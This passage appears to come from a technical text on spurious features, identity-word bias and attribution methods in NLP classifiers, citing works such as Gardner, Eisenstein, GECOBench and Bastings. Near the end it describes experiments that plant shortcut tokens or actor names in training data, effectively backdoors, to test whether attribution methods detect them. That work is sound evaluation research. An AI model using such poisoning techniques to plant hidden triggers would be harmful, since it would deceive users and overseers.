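Researchers often call a suspicious highlighted word a spurious feature, but they use "spurious" in at least three senses, and a word can be spurious in one sense but not another.

The statistical sense comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels,

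$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

They argue that understanding language is a problem of this kind, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" should not by itself count as evidence of a positive review, because a reviewer may negate it or use it sarcastically.

To find words that break the rule, they compare the observed share of a label among the $n$ examples containing a word, $\hat{p}$, with the expected share $p_0$:

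$$z^* = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Testing thousands of words would produce many false discoveries, so they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 28,000 words at a level of 0.01, $z^*$ must exceed about 5. In the Wikipedia toxicity data, "gay" appears in about 640 comments, of which 58% are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments, so its $z^*$ is about 42.

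Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector who discards a fraction $r$ of the examples that pair the word with one label. The other label then makes up $1/(2-r)$ of the word's remaining examples, or two thirds when $r$ is one half. As the dataset grows, this share stays the same but $z^*$ rises. Models learn such patterns. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, words with high $z^*$ raised a model's probability for the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low $z^*$ did.

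This definition is a problem for moderators because "idiot" would fail the test just as "gay" would. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps a system classify real reviews. They object that it reveals little about whether the system understands language, but moderators don't usually want to know that.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) disputes that all these correlations have the same status. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise if the reviewers happen to like pizza. But changing "pizza" to "movie" does not change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" can reverse it. A feature is spurious in the causal sense if it predicts the label but changing the feature would not change the true label.

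His toy model shows that a word can correlate with sentiment without affecting it, or affect sentiment without correlating with it. Half of its reviews are about pizza and half about sushi. Praise for pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the two opposite combinations each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is therefore $(1+\alpha)/2$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, that is 80%, even though the food never determines the sentiment. In a dataset with equal numbers of reviews containing "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing", each of these words appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, yet changing any one of them reverses the meaning.

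Word counts can therefore reveal candidates, but someone who knows the task has to decide which are causally irrelevant. In Eisenstein's example, the sentiment of a film review should not change with the identity of the actors, although popular actors may well appear in better-reviewed films. But his criterion cannot distinguish "wasn't" from "great", since changing either word changes the label.

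In the normative sense, a cue is spurious if it predicts the label but the system should not use it. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts résumés. One notion of fairness requires it to rely on skills and not on names or pronouns, even if those would make it more accurate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Most asked whether the cue was relevant to the task, whether it would hold in new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it would do harm. Two developers can therefore agree on every measurement of a highlighted word and still disagree about whether it is spurious.

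The table applies the three senses of "spurious" to words from this section. A word is spurious in Gardner and colleagues' sense if the first answer in its row is yes. Eisenstein's sense requires the first two answers to be yes.

| Word and task | Correlates with the label? | True label survives a change of word? | Wrong to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing", sentiment of a review | Yes | Often not | No |
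| "pizza", sentiment of a review | Yes | Yes | Only because it causes errors |
| "Muslims" in an attack, hate speech | Yes | Only if the new word names a protected group | No, in combination with hostility |
| "gay" in a self-description, toxicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Joshi and colleagues explain why "Muslims" and "pizza" need different treatment. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which here is the chance that adding the feature produces the true label, not the model's prediction. Nearly every word is somewhat spurious by this measure, so they also separate spurious features by whether they are necessary. Irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a review, are neither necessary nor sufficient. Negation words are not sufficient, but they are necessary in many sentences, and even a perfect reader has to use them. The name of a group in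 an attack on that group is likewise necessary but not sufficient.

Whether a word is a legitimate cue also depends on context. A film title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but it becomes necessary in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". A word can also be both a legitimate cue and overrepresented in the data. Joshi and colleagues note that "not" does create contradictions, but that the people who wrote one dataset also overused it when writing them. The same may be true of "gay" in toxic comments, since the word is essential to some attacks.

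*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which make a change that should not affect the label, such as swapping one group for another, from sensitivity tests, which make a change that should reverse it. A word that is necessary for the task needs both tests, while an irrelevant word has to pass only the invariance test.

### Gender and race in sentiment models

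Sentiment is the simpler case, since gender and race seldom have any role in how the task is defined. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) used this assumption to build a well-known test, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, from 8,640 short sentences based on eleven templates. Seven templates contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four do not, as in "I saw my mom in the market". Each sentence refers to a person by a noun phrase such as "my son" or "my daughter", or by one of forty first names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women.

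The researchers used the corpus as a hidden second test in a 2018 competition. Fifty teams had built systems that rated tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the text is). For each of the 219 entries, a paired test checked whether scores were consistently higher for one gender or race. The table counts the entries by result.

| Rating | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gender difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant race difference |
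|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with African American names, and higher joy scores to sentences with European American names. The differences were small. Among systems with a significant difference, the average gap was at most 0.03 for gender and about 0.01 for race, although the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34. The race gaps are smaller partly because each comparison averages over twenty names for each group.

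A system could respond to gender and still show no significant difference. The significance test detects a consistent preference, so a model that treats individual sentences very unevenly can pass if its errors cancel out. This happened on the four emotions, where the systems without a significant difference had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, larger than those of the other systems. Most of these systems also did poorly on ordinary tweets.

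The competition's tweets cannot be the only source of the pattern. A simple baseline trained only on them gave slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores to European American names, the opposite of what most entries did. Many teams had also used pre-trained representations and word lists, which may have introduced the other associations.

In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) later ran the same sentences through four small language models and asked them to rate emotional intensity from 1 to 100. The average gender gap was below 3.5 points for every emotion. Three of the four models scored sentences about women higher on average for all four emotions, including fear, where most of the 2018 systems had scored sentences about men higher. The racial gaps for anger and fear had no common direction. Part of these gaps may be noise, since the models sampled their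 answers with some randomness.

Kardkovács and colleagues compared fourteen ready-made sentiment classifiers with three small language models. The classifiers failed between 1.3% and 24.6% of the gender tests and between 2.5% and 29.8% of the race tests. A model for tweets about finance did worst on both, but such tweets are very different from test sentences about someone's mother. The language models failed at most 5.2% of the gender tests and 2.7% of the race tests. Short templates may miss some problems, since the researchers found that rewording a sentence about a programmer could expose a gender difference that the original had not.

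*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a somewhat newer model, showed no significant difference between men and women when inferring suffering, pain or anger from image captions. The study counts a model as unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often to both genders. This is a normative choice, made because there is no objective distribution of emotions by gender to compare against.

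All the race results depend on first names, which are an imperfect stand-in for race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. The choice of cue could reverse the direction of the apparent bias. A model that treats "Lakisha" and "Amanda" alike may still react to the word "Black" or to dialect.

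### Hard cases

A slur names a group and expresses contempt for it in a single word. Abuse classifiers are meant to detect that hostility, and hate speech classifiers are also meant to detect its target, so a slur should get a high attribution score in a sound model, and that score is not evidence of bias. The neutral name of the same group should not get a similar score in harmless text.

When members of a group reclaim a slur, the word remains a legitimate cue, but words such as "we" or "my" that suggest the speaker belongs to the group should be able to outweigh it. If they do not, the model is misusing context and wrongly flags comments by the people the policy should protect. When a comment contains no sign of who is speaking, a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell whether it is an attack, and lowering the slur's weight would let real attacks through.

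The clearest cases are self-descriptions such as "I am a gay man" or "I am a Muslim woman", where the identity word does not support a label of hate, abuse or negative sentiment. If checking the model's output confirms that the word raises the score for such a label, the model is biased, however often the word appeared in toxic training comments.

Counter-speech answers hate and often repeats it, as in "Calling Muslims vermin is disgraceful". Both "Muslims" and "vermin" are reasonable cues here. The developer should check whether "calling" and "disgraceful" pull the prediction the other way, because a model that gives them too little weight may label the reply as hate. Wessel and Horych found a similar mistake in their news classifier, which recognised 92% of unbiased sentences without quotations but only 48% of those that quoted a biased statement. They used template sentences and a different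 task, so these figures do not carry over to hate speech. Swapping "Muslims" for "Christians" might not reveal the mistake in a hate speech classifier, because the model could misread both sentences equally.

In a film review, "she" expresses no sentiment by itself, but it can change the meaning of the words around it. "She is monstrous" may describe a well-played villain, while "It is monstrous" probably condemns the film. A sentiment model therefore has a good reason to distinguish "she" from "it", so an attribution method that deletes "she" or replaces it with "it" may give the word a high score. The model has no such reason to distinguish "she" from "he" in the same sentence, so the highlight points to gender bias only if replacing "she" with "he" changes the prediction.

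## Model bias and data artefacts behind the same highlight

When a highlighted word should not affect a classifier's output, the developer has to find out whether the fault lies in the training data, the model or both. A data artefact is an association between a word and the label that comes from how people collected or labelled the texts. A model relies on a word if changing only that word changes the model's output. Model bias occurs when a model relies on a sensitive word, or a proxy for one, in a way the task does not justify. Artefacts often cause bias, but a model does not always rely on an artefact in its data, and it can be biased even when its training data are balanced.

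### Four cases

The developer can ask whether the word correlates with the label in the training data and whether the model relies on it. The two answers combine into four cases.

| Correlates with the label? | Model relies on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "gay" in "I am a gay man": most training comments with the word were toxic, and it raises the model's toxicity score |
| Yes | No | "she" in "She gives a dull performance": the training reviews were harsher on films about women, but the model uses only "dull" |
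| No | Yes | "kitchen" in "He is in the kitchen": a model that guesses gender links the word to women, although its training sentences put men and women there equally often |
| No | No | "Muslim" in "My Muslim neighbour recommended this awful film": the word is equally common in good and bad reviews, and the model uses only "awful" |

Eisenstein's pizza and sushi reviews illustrate a different question, whether the true label depends on the word. A model can rely on a word that has no effect on the true label, as in the first and third rows.

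The second case may occur often with rare words. In the Wikipedia toxicity data, "lesbian" appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments, yet its average attribution score in Liu and Avci's classifier was close to zero. Only about 50 of the comments contained the word, which may have been too few for the model to learn the association. But a model may still use a word that has a low attribution score.

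If the model does not rely on the highlighted word, the attribution is wrong. The next section covers such errors. The third case is the easiest to misjudge, because a developer who only counts words in the training data will find nothing wrong.

### Words that cancel out other words

A model can have a good statistical reason to rely on a word that does not correlate with the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest, $s$, together with a disturbance, $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

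$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The label is $s$, and the disturbance is independent of it, so the second sensor alone predicts the label no better than guessing. A linear model that uses both sensors gives

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)\,d$$

The disturbance disappears only if $w_2 = -w_1$, so the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. This model gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, even though that sensor contains no information about the label. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

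A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In the researchers' second example, the informative sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other sensor 0.04. The best combination reaches 0.92, and it gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general ratio for two features with normally distributed noise:

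$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise. The ratio has no upper limit.

A pronoun can play the same role in text. Suppose a sentiment model counts grim words such as "bleak" and "terrifying" in film reviews. A negative opinion adds one grim word to a review, and so does the horror genre, since critics call even a good horror film terrifying. All the horror films in this dataset have heroines, so their reviews contain "she", while the reviews of dramas do not. The dataset has equal numbers of the following four kinds of review:

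| Review | Grim words | "she" | Grim words minus "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama, positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drama, negative | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horror, positive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horror, negative | 2 | 1 | 1 |

"She" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it does not correlate with sentiment. But a model that only counts grim words cannot distinguish negative drama reviews from positive horror reviews, and classifies at most 75% of reviews correctly. Subtracting 1 for "she" cancels the effect of genre, so the model classifies every review correctly.

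Attribution methods then highlight the pronoun. In the positive horror review, deleting "she" raises the model's negativity score from 0 to 1, so occlusion gives the word −1, as large as the +1 it gives the grim word. SHAP can be even more misleading. If it fills in absent words from the average review, "she" scores −0.5 and the grim word scores 0, because reviews contain one grim word on average. SHAP then highlights only "she", as evidence for a positive rating, so a developer might conclude that the model favours women.

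Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, warn against this conclusion. In their example, a hiring model puts some weight on a protected attribute. The model may be exploiting information the attribute contains about future work performance, or it may be using the attribute to remove that attribute's influence from other features, which makes the output less dependent on it. Their analysis and that of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues cover gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, all of which can highlight suppressors. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found in simulated data that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

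The pronoun in the film example is still a problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that changing the disturbance in the two-sensor example has no effect on the output, because the resulting changes in the two sensors cancel out. In the film reviews, this corresponds to changing the genre, which alters the grim words and the pronoun together. But if only the pronoun in the positive horror review is changed, from "she" to "he", the model calls the review negative, and it would do the same to a favourable review of a horror film with a male lead. The model is therefore biased under the definition above, even though "she" does not correlate with sentiment in its training data and its average output is the same for reviews with and without the word. Balancing the labels for each pronoun would not help, because they are already balanced, so the developer would need reviews of horror films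 about men.

Accuracy tests also fail to reveal that a highlighted word is a suppressor. A common check deletes the highlighted feature and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the highlight was correct. Deleting "she" lowers this model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the highlight passes this check.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. One of their examples is a patient's age, which helps a model interpret blood pressure even if age does not predict the disease. Another is the lighting in photographs. How often pronouns or identity words act as suppressors in text classifiers is an open question, so a developer should check for this possibility.

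### Where the reliance comes from

A model can come to rely on a sensitive word because of how its training texts were selected or labelled, or because of pretraining or training itself.

Selection creates an association when a background factor influences both which words appear in a text and which label it gets. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* traces spurious correlations to such factors. For example, if a website's moderators mostly collected comments from bitter arguments about gay marriage, the topic would explain both the word "gay" and the insults. The word would then predict toxicity even if every label were correct. Eisenstein argues that how often a word appears with a label changes more easily between sources of text than the word's meaning does. A model that has learned this association is therefore likely to make mistakes on another website where people use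 "gay" mostly in ordinary conversation.

Labelling errors can create the association even in a representative sample. Suppose raters wrongly mark 20 of every 100 harmless comments containing "gay" as toxic, but only 5 of every 100 other harmless comments. A model trained on these labels learns the raters' mistakes. If the same raters labelled the test comments, test accuracy will not reveal the problem, because a model that repeats their mistakes scores better.

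A pretrained model such as BERT has already learned from a large collection of text when the developer starts to train it on their own data. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) give historical novels as an example of text that shows women less often than men and in narrower roles. A model pretrained on such books may link "kitchen" to women and keep that link in a new task where it is useless.

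Training can also amplify an association. About 58% of the Wikipedia comments containing the word "gay" are labelled toxic, so a model that could use only that word would be right most often by calling all of them toxic. Real models also use the other words, which usually makes the effect smaller, but it can remain large in short comments, where there are few other words to use.

The evidence that separates these sources lies mostly in the data:

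| Source | What a developer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Selection | New raters agree with the labels, but the association is weaker in texts from elsewhere |
| Labelling | New raters reject many of the toxic labels on comments that contain the word |
| Pretraining | The task's own training data show no association, yet the model relies on the word |
| Amplification | The model predicts the label for a larger share of the word's texts than the share that have it |

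Several sources can act at once, and an attribution score cannot separate them. Suppose four developers each arrive at the toy toxicity model's weight of 1.5 for "gay" through a different source. Any given attribution method will return the same scores for all four models, because it computes them from the model, the text and often a baseline, without any information about how the model was produced. The meaning of a weight also depends on the data. In the film example, the weight of −1 for "she" corrects for genre. If the pronoun were unrelated to genre, the same weight would be a bonus for films about women.

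### A benchmark with balanced gender

GECOBench is designed to isolate the effect of pretraining by balancing the task's own data. The researchers took sentences about human characters from the plot summaries in Wikipedia articles on 100 popular books. They wrote each of 1,610 sentences in a female, a male and a non-binary form, which gives 4,830 sentences. Of these, 3,864 are for training and 966 for testing. The classifier has to identify which form each sentence takes.

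The dataset has two versions. In one, only the words that refer to the grammatical subject change, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In the other, every gendered word changes, so the aunt also becomes an uncle or a "Parent's Sibling". The subject-only version is harder because it requires identifying whom each gendered word refers to.

Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2024) explain in the study's preprint that four annotators made the changes by hand after GPT-4 identified names and gendered words inconsistently. The preprint's appendix describes data files with only the female and male forms, so it is unclear whether random guessing would get a third or half of the test sentences right. The answer matters for judging the weakest model below.

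The forms of a sentence differ only in their gendered words, so a word such as "kitchen" appears equally often with each label. The researchers checked this balance by counting how often gendered words co-occur with the other words. In the version where every gendered word changes, each form accounts for about 33% of these pairs. In the subject-only version, the shares are about 36% for male, 33% for female and 30% for non-binary sentences.

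The benchmark judges attributions by what the researchers call the statistical association property. A method has this property if every word to which it gives a clearly non-zero score correlates with the label. In these sentences only the altered words should therefore get high scores. To measure how close a method comes, the researchers scale its scores for a sentence so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, then calculate the mass accuracy:

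$$\mathrm{MA} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j h_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of words, $s_j$ is the scaled score of word $j$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the researchers altered the word and 0 otherwise. Suppose they altered only "She" in "She prepares dinner in the kitchen", and a method gives "She" 0.6, "kitchen" 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other words. Its mass accuracy is 0.6. When several words are altered, ignoring some of them doesn't lower a method's mass accuracy, because a model may need only one of them.

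The experiment used several trained versions of BERT, with the model's parts grouped into embeddings, attention layers and a final classification layer. Retrained parts started from random values, while fine-tuned parts started from BERT's pretrained values. The experiment also included a small model with one attention layer, trained from scratch so that it could not inherit anything from pretraining. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

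| Model | Embeddings | Attention layers | Classification layer | Accuracy, all gendered words | Accuracy, subject only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ZS | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT-C | Unchanged | Unchanged | Retrained | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT-CE | Retrained | Unchanged | Retrained | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT-CEf | Fine-tuned | Unchanged | Retrained | 99.8% | 97.4% |
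| BERT-CEfAf | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Retrained | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| OLA-CEA (small model) | From scratch | From scratch | From scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

The small model's accuracy on the subject-only version varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

Wilming and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to these models, including LIME, two versions of SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. They added two baselines, one that gives every word a random score and one that calculates the covariance between each word and the label from the data, without using the classifier.

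For most methods, mass accuracy stayed below 0.25 on the subject-only version and often rose above 0.25 on the other. Part of that difference arises because random scores have an expected mass accuracy equal to the share of altered words, which in the sentence about the aunt is 2 out of 7 (0.29) in one version and 3 out of 7 (0.43) in the other. Integrated gradients did best on the BERT models, and LIME and one version of SHAP were also among the best methods, but none matched the covariance baseline. Scores were generally higher on the small model, where gradient times input came very close to the baseline.

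The main finding is that, in the version where every gendered word changes, the two models with retrained or fine-tuned embeddings and unchanged attention layers had higher mass accuracy than BERT-C and BERT-CEfAf. All four models did the task with 98.7% to 99.8% accuracy, so differences in performance can hardly explain the result. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias that affects the attributions.

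BERT-CEfAf does not fit this account neatly, because its embeddings were fine-tuned too. They may have changed very little, though, because of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. According to the preprint, the rate was 2,000 times as large for BERT-CEf (0.01) as for BERT-CEfAf (0.000005).

The researchers advise caution when developers use attributions to debug sentiment and toxicity classifiers. A method may highlight gendered words because of bias rather than what the words mean, and developers cannot tell whether an apparent flaw comes from the model or from an artefact in the data. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, because it used one pretrained model and a task in which gendered words are the correct answer. In sentiment analysis, gendered words are usually irrelevant.

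### When a benchmark error is a correct highlight

Suppose an attribution method highlights "kitchen" in one of these sentences. GECOBench counts this as an error because the word does not correlate with the label. But if the model uses "kitchen" to predict gender, the highlight is faithful, meaning it matches what the model relies on, and it reveals a bias that a developer would want to know about.

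A small model shows how this could happen without any loss of accuracy. Let the logit for "female", in a choice between female and male, be

$$z = 6 \cdot \text{she} - 6 \cdot \text{he} + 1 \cdot \text{kitchen}$$

The model gives "She is in the kitchen" a logit of 7 and "He is in the kitchen" a logit of −5, classifying both correctly. In the first sentence, "she" accounts for 6/7 of the logit and "kitchen" for 1/7, giving a mass accuracy of 0.86. This is 0.14 below the maximum, even though the attribution describes the model perfectly. Without a pronoun to go on, the model gives "The cook is in the kitchen" a 0.73 probability of being about a woman. The GECOBench test sentences would not reveal this error because each contains a word that indicates the correct gender.

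Further training on balanced sentences would do little to remove the weight on "kitchen". Training adjusts a model in proportion to its errors, and with logits of 7 and −5 there is almost no error left. High accuracy on balanced data is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost what it learned in pretraining. High accuracy does limit how strong the influence of "kitchen" can be, because every sentence about a kitchen appears in all its forms, and a model that based its answer on "kitchen" alone would get most of them wrong.

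Low mass accuracy thus has at least two explanations. The model may rely on words it should ignore, or the method may highlight words the model ignores. Wilming and colleagues name model bias and suppressors as possible causes. Suppressors are plausible in the subject-only version. If a model adds up the gendered words in "He touches the heart of his Aunt", it has to discount "Aunt" to get the right answer, although the word is the same in the female and male forms and does not correlate with the label.

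The improvement after retraining the embeddings suggests that at least part of the problem comes from the model, since the methods and the sentences stayed the same. This is not conclusive, because new embeddings could also make a model easier for the methods to describe. To settle the matter, the researchers would have had to replace "kitchen" with another word and see whether the predictions changed, but their reported results compare only attributions.

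### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement over "kitchen" comes from two standards of correctness. By the model-centred standard, a highlight is correct if the model relies on the word. By the data-centred standard, it is correct if the word carries information in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that SHAP can follow either standard, depending on how it fills in the absent words, those outside $S$, when it calculates $v(S)$:

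$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(S)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid S]$$

The first version, called interventional, ignores the words in $S$ when it fills in the others. The second, called observational, takes them into account.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a sentence contains "kitchen" and 0 otherwise, and half the sentences in a dataset contain both "she" and "kitchen" while the other half contain neither. The average output is 0.5. For a sentence with both words, interventional SHAP gives "kitchen" 0.5 and "she" 0, because adding "she" never changes the output. Observational SHAP gives each word 0.25, because "kitchen" can be inferred from "she" in this dataset.

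The attribution of 0.25 to "she" wrongly implies that the model reads the word, but it does show that sentences about women get higher outputs. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational SHAP also assigned importance to body mass index, which the model had never received, because it correlates with the features the model did use. They suggest using this effect to detect when a model still depends on a sensitive feature through proxies after its developers have removed that feature, although a simple correlation analysis can find proxies too.

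Two further experiments show that interventional and observational SHAP scores are useful for different purposes. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking placed some features near the top that the model hardly used. In the second, they simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because the model used only some of the genes in correlated groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes up the same distinction in fairness tests on US census data.

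However, "data-centred" can mean different things. Observational SHAP measures what a word implies about the model's output, while GECOBench tests whether the word correlates with the true label. The two can give different results for a suppressor. In the positive horror review, observational SHAP gives "she" a score of −0.25, even though the word is uncorrelated with sentiment.

A debugger needs different standards at different steps:

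| Question | Standard | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on this word? | Model-centred | Change the word and compare the outputs |
| Why did the model learn to rely on it? | Data-centred | Word counts, new labels, texts from other sources |
| Do proxies still carry the group's influence after the word is gone? | Both | Find words that correlate with the group, then change them |
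| Did the repair work? | Model-centred | Repeat the first check on the new model |

Starting with the data-centred standard would be a mistake, because the developer would dismiss a highlight on "kitchen" as noise when the model does use the word. The model-centred standard is not enough on its own, since a developer who has confirmed that the model relies on "gay" still does not know whether to relabel the comments, collect different ones or replace the pretrained model.

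For the same reason, a method's rank on GECOBench is a poor guide to choosing a tool for the first step. The covariance baseline, which set the standard there, never runs the classifier, so it would give "kitchen" the same near-zero score whether the model relies heavily on the word or ignores it. A developer can use it to look for associations in the training data, but not to find out whether the model has learned them.

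## When the attribution method itself is wrong

A film review in SST2, a sentiment classification dataset, contains the name "eastwood". Bastings and colleagues applied four attribution methods to a BERT model's prediction for this review. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associates certain names with good or bad reviews could take this example as evidence for or against the idea, depending on the method.

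Part of the disagreement may arise because the gradient norm ignores sign. A word that pushes strongly against the prediction can rank first by gradient norm and last in a signed ranking. But the four displays alone cannot show which method is right.

### Planting words with a known effect

To compare the methods fairly, Bastings and colleagues needed models whose most important words they knew in advance. They made them by planting shortcuts, which are tokens that give away the label:

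1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Insert them at random positions in copies of existing texts, and label each copy according to a fixed rule. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain a shortcut. Near-perfect accuracy shows that the model trained on the enlarged dataset has learned the rule. Chance accuracy from the other model shows that nothing else in these texts gives away the label.
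5. Apply the attribution methods to the model that has learned the rule, and see how high they rank the planted tokens.

The models passed both checks. Those trained with shortcuts labelled at least 99.7% of the test texts correctly, and those trained without them got 50%.

In the simplest of the three rules, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

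Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts and $k$ is the number of planted tokens in the rule (one or two). Mean rank is how far down the list a developer must read, on average, to find them all. If a method ranks one of two planted tokens first and the other tenth, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 10.

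The table shows precision for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Each cell lists results for a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair. The Toxicity dataset consists of Wikipedia comments.

| Model | Method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
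| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
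| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |

The single-token rule most resembles a toxicity model that reacts to the word "gay". For this rule, precision is the share of texts in which the planted token ranks first. In the toxicity test on BERT, the gradient norm ranked it first in 99% of texts. Gradient times input did so in only 41%, as did integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. A developer using either of the last two methods would usually have seen another word ranked first, although the planted token alone decided the label.

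No method did best everywhere. The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT but found the single token in only 37% of the LSTM's toxicity texts. Gradient times input always found it in those texts, but its precision fell to 0.35 on IMDB when the rule also required a second token.

Settings that users rarely report also affected the results. Averaging the components of the gradient vector, instead of taking the vector's length, reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. LIME ranked the single toxicity token first in 67% of texts with 100 altered copies of each text, and in 98% with 1,000 copies.

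Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm, the method that ranked "eastwood" first, for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. Their recommendation makes the ranking more credible but does not confirm it, because the planted tokens in their tests completely determined the label, whereas a name in a real review probably only shifts the prediction. The results also come from a single training run per model.

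Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used shortcuts closer to the Eastwood case. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, so about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a shortcut. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to answer a prompt with one of two labels. The model classified 84% of positive reviews correctly, but 54% when they inserted the name linked to negative reviews.

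The researchers compared the scores of this name with those of random names in 1,000 positive reviews. LIME distinguished this name from the random ones better than integrated gradients did. So did a new method that traces the label back through the model's attention heads, which move information between words. But if the model collects the meaning of a whole sentence at the final full stop, the new method gives the full stop the high score.

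### Preferences for positions and kinds of word

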